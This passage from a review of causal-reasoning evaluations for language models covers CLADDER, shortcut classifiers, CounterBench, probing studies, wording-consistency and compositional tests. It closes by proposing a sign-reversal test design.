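Developers usually train on one part of a question set and test on another, so these models may not have seen the exact test questions. But QuaRel's stories all draw on the same 19 properties, so its training questions teach most of the relations its test questions need. This probably helps explain why Flan-T5, which also trained on QuaRel, beat the much stronger GPT-4 there (section 6). Scores from models with this training show how well the models learned a particular kind of question, and are weak evidence about unfamiliar relations.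 Nobody outside the companies that make the leading commercial models can check what those models were trained on.

### Questions built to defeat recall

A program can write questions that no model has seen. *CLADDER* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this for questions about causes and probabilities. Its program picks a causal diagram of three or four yes/no quantities, a type of question and a set of probabilities. It calculates the answer by the formal rules of causal inference, then turns everything into an English story.

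In one example, vaccination lowers the death rate from 7% to 5.8% among vulnerable people and from 4% to 1% among everyone else. Yet 5% of vaccinated people die, compared with 4.5% of unvaccinated people, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. Half the population is vulnerable, so the average effect of vaccination is 0.5 × (-1.2) + 0.5 × (-3) = -2.1 percentage points, and the correct answer to "Does vaccination increase the likelihood of death?" is no. A model that compared only the overall rates would wrongly answer yes.

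Each story comes in one of three versions. The commonsense version uses familiar causes and effects. The anti-commonsense version swaps in something irrelevant, for example by having smoking affect ear shape. The nonsense version uses invented words such as "zory" and "qixy". A model that relies on recalled facts should do worse on the last two.

GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) hardly did:

| GPT-4 | Commonsense (%) | Nonsense (%) | Anti-commonsense (%) |
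|---|---|---|---|
| direct question | 62.3 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| step-by-step causal instructions | 69.3 | 71.6 | 70.1 |

So GPT-4 gained little from familiar stories, but its accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Misreading the story wasn't the main cause of its errors. It identified the quantities and arrows in the diagrams almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 99 and 97, but recognised the type of question only about half the time.

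Newer models do far better. Vamosi (*CRAwDAD*, 2025) tested two open reasoning models on all 10,112 questions. Qwen3 32B got 84.2% right and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 got 78.0%. When the two models criticised each other's answers, they reached 89.4% and 87.5%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94 to 95% on each of the original sets, including the nonsense and anti-commonsense ones, and 94.5% on a "hard" set that reverses the signs in the "easy" set's stories. Recall of everyday facts can't explain these scores.

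### Learning the question generator

Clarke and colleagues suspect a different kind of recall. CLADDER's questions have been public since 2023, so a model may have learned patterns in how the program generates them, even if it has never seen a particular question. In the vaccination example, someone could get the right answer by comparing only 7% with 5.8%. In many CLADDER questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to get the right answer.

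A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, got 87% of 9,866 newly generated questions right after training on superficial features such as a question's length, certain words and a few of its probabilities. Four small language models trained on CLADDER's public questions started between 52% and 64% accuracy, passed 80% after 2,000 examples and passed 94% after 16,000.

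This makes the overall score a poor measure of reasoning. But the results for separate types of question don't fit the idea that the leading models use the same shortcuts:

| System | All questions (%) | Selection questions (%) | Questions without chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| random forest | 86.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7 | 58.6 | 88.9 |
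| GPT-5.5, no reasoning (2026) | 81.4 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5 | 69.7 | 93.4 |

The selection questions concern a group chosen by two causes at once. For example, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, so the two are negatively correlated among admitted students. The answer is always "no" when the question asks whether talent affects hard work, and always "yes" when it asks whether talent does not affect hard work. This is the easiest shortcut in the set, so a model that had learned the patterns in how the questions were generated should get these right first, but GPT-5.2 got only 58.6% of them. The last column covers counterfactual questions in worlds with no randomness. The random forest was no better than guessing there, while the newest models got about 94%. So the newest models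 are probably doing something that the random forest can't, at least when they reason before answering.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a correct calculation requires. Without the causal diagram and background conditions, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. Without some or all of the probabilities, they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The models can therefore get answers right without the calculation, but the test doesn't show how. They may have learned patterns in how the questions were generated, or they may have guessed from the story, since these questions left out the versions with invented words or anti-commonsense stories.

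Small deletions caused stranger failures. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong after "hard" was removed from "hard-working". That deletion would make little difference to a reasoner that understood the question.

### A suspicious score of 50%

Finally, Clarke and colleagues tested OpenAI models on CounterBench, another set of questions in invented words. Every model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and the researchers conclude that the skill shown on CLADDER doesn't carry over.

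A CounterBench question in *FLEx* (2026) casts doubt on this. In the question, Blorn causes Fizo, either Fizo or Blorn causes Plim, and Plim leads through two more steps to Jext. Given that Plim occurred, would Jext have occurred without Fizo? The answer is yes, because Fizo needs Blorn, so Blorn must have occurred, and Blorn causes Plim without Fizo's help. This takes only a few steps, and GPT-5 averaged 99.9% on the questions in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), which go up to depth 11.

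It would be very odd if three years of progress had made no difference to puzzles this simple. A problem with the answer key or the required one-word answers seems at least as likely. In the *FLEx* example, the model correctly concludes that "Jext would still occur" but then gives the wrong answer, "no". The random forest got 79.1% on CounterBench, so this set also has superficial patterns.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar mismatch between models' internal numbers and their answers. They gave eight open models, most of them versions of Qwen2.5 from 2024, 80 CLADDER questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense. The models answered between 35% and 53% correctly. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers just before it answers, using only commonsense questions. It still recovered the right answer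 at least 96.9% of the time.

A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, though a probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. Changing the internal state along the one direction the researchers had identified barely affected the answers, but replacing the whole state at one layer with the state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of one model's 42 wrong answers.

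### The same question in other words

Another way to look for reasoning is to ask the same question in two wordings. "Does deforestation cause nutrient loss?" and "Is nutrient loss caused by deforestation?" have the same answer, so a model that answers them differently must be reacting to the wording.

Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The models filled in the steps between cause and effect for 276 causal claims about climate change from Reddit and X, which produced 83,688 links. Each model then judged its own links, phrased in both the active and the passive voice. The researchers also asked about each link with cause and effect swapped, as in "Does nutrient loss cause deforestation?"

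| Links | Disagreement between active and passive |
|---|---|
| original direction | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| reversed direction | 0.25 to 0.51 |

The models also judged about half of the reversed links to be causal, which isn't always a mistake because the climate has feedback loops. For example, melting ice exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight and melt more ice. Comparing active and passive wordings avoids this problem, because the answers should match even when nobody knows the right one. This is useful here because the ten students who checked some of the chains barely agreed with each other.

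The gap between the two rows partly reflects how Allein and colleagues measured disagreement. One measure is the share of all links on which the answers differ, and the other is the same share among only the links that got at least one "yes". Suppose a model says "yes" to 50 of 100 links in each wording, and 40 of these are the same. Its answers differ on 20 links, so the first measure is 20/100 = 0.20 and the second is 20/60 = 0.33. When nearly every answer is "yes", as in the original direction, the two measures are almost equal. They also ran each question only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would appear even with the same wording. The test shows that these models' judgments were unstable, but not exactly how much of the instability the passive caused.

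### Do the parts agree with the whole?

Someone who knows that A raises B and B raises C should also know that A raises C. BERT often failed a check like this on WIQA (section 6). *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, ICML 2025) uses a numerical version of this check.

The researchers used a story about a party. One guest, Xinyu, needs seven or more candies to be happy. Another, Ara, needs either seven or more candies or for Xinyu to be happy. Similar rules link the other guests in a network that ends with Yasmin. Given how the candies are distributed, a model has to say who is happy, and then who would be happy if, for example, Xinyu were happy regardless of the number of candies. From many such answers, the researchers estimated how much one guest's happiness raises the chance of another's.

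In this network, Xinyu's effect on Yasmin equals the product of the effects at each stage between them, as with the storm and the spoiled food in section 3. So a model's direct answers about Xinyu and Yasmin should match the product of its answers about those stages. The researchers tested seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families, including OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1.

Only o1 gave answers that were both correct and consistent. GPT-4o did well on the parts of the path when its prompt included worked examples, and more than 95% of the products calculated from its answers were close to the right value, but its direct estimates for the whole path were never close. Some of its written explanations left out one of the causes of a guest's happiness, and others stopped partway through the network.

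Recall is not a good explanation for GPT-4o's success on the parts, because the prompt gives every fact about this party. The model seems to have applied single relations correctly but failed to follow a longer path. This evidence comes from only one small problem. Even consistent answers to the parts and the whole wouldn't prove reasoning, because a model could have learned both from the same textbook. Maasch and colleagues call success on such tasks necessary but not sufficient.

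### Questions from research papers

Specialist facts might be harder to recall than everyday ones. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built the 8,422 multiple-choice questions in *MDC-Bench* from papers in seven fields, because models already answer commonsense causal questions almost perfectly. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, got 84.6% right, and 59.3% when it had to pick the two strongest of four options.

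These scores are weak evidence of whether models reason or recall. The papers are published, so models may have trained on them. DeepSeek also wrote the questions and ranked the options, and some of its rankings may be arguable. Qwen2.5 7B, a small 2024 model, scored 81.4%, only three points below Claude, which suggests the questions don't separate strong reasoners from weak ones. Testing models on results that came out after their training ended is a better check, and Vivalt's forecasts of economic experiments (section 8) are the best example so far.

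### A sharper test for signs

A test of whether a model reasons with signs should change the stated relations and check that the answer changes with them. Suppose the prompt tells the model to use only the stated links and asks what happens to sleep when exercise increases. The model can answer "rises", "falls" or "can't tell":

| Version | Stated links | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | more exercise, less stress; more stress, less sleep | rises |
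| one sign reversed | more exercise, *more* stress; more stress, less sleep | falls |
| one link removed | more exercise, less stress | can't tell |
| opposing path added | the familiar links, plus: more exercise directly reduces sleep | can't tell |
| invented words | more dax, less wug; more wug, less fep | rises (fep, when dax increases) |

A model that relies on what it has read about exercise would answer "rises" to the first four versions and get only one right. A model that can reason only about familiar topics would fail the version with invented words. A model that passes that version but fails the one with the reversed sign can reason, but it answers from what it learned in training when the text contradicts it, as GPT-4o did with the stories in section 7. If a model had to get all five versions right to earn credit, random guessing would succeed once in 243 tries on average.

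Each set should also include flipped questions, active and passive wordings, and separate questions about every link. Longer chains would show where a model starts making errors. The test should follow Clarke and colleagues' suggestions to keep the program that writes the questions private and to compare every language model with a simple classifier trained on any examples that become public. No published test seems to do all of this.

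Even a perfect score would show only that a model applies the signs it is given. To test whether it knows the signs of real relations, researchers would need to have it forecast experiments whose results are not yet public, and score the direction of each forecast as well as its size.
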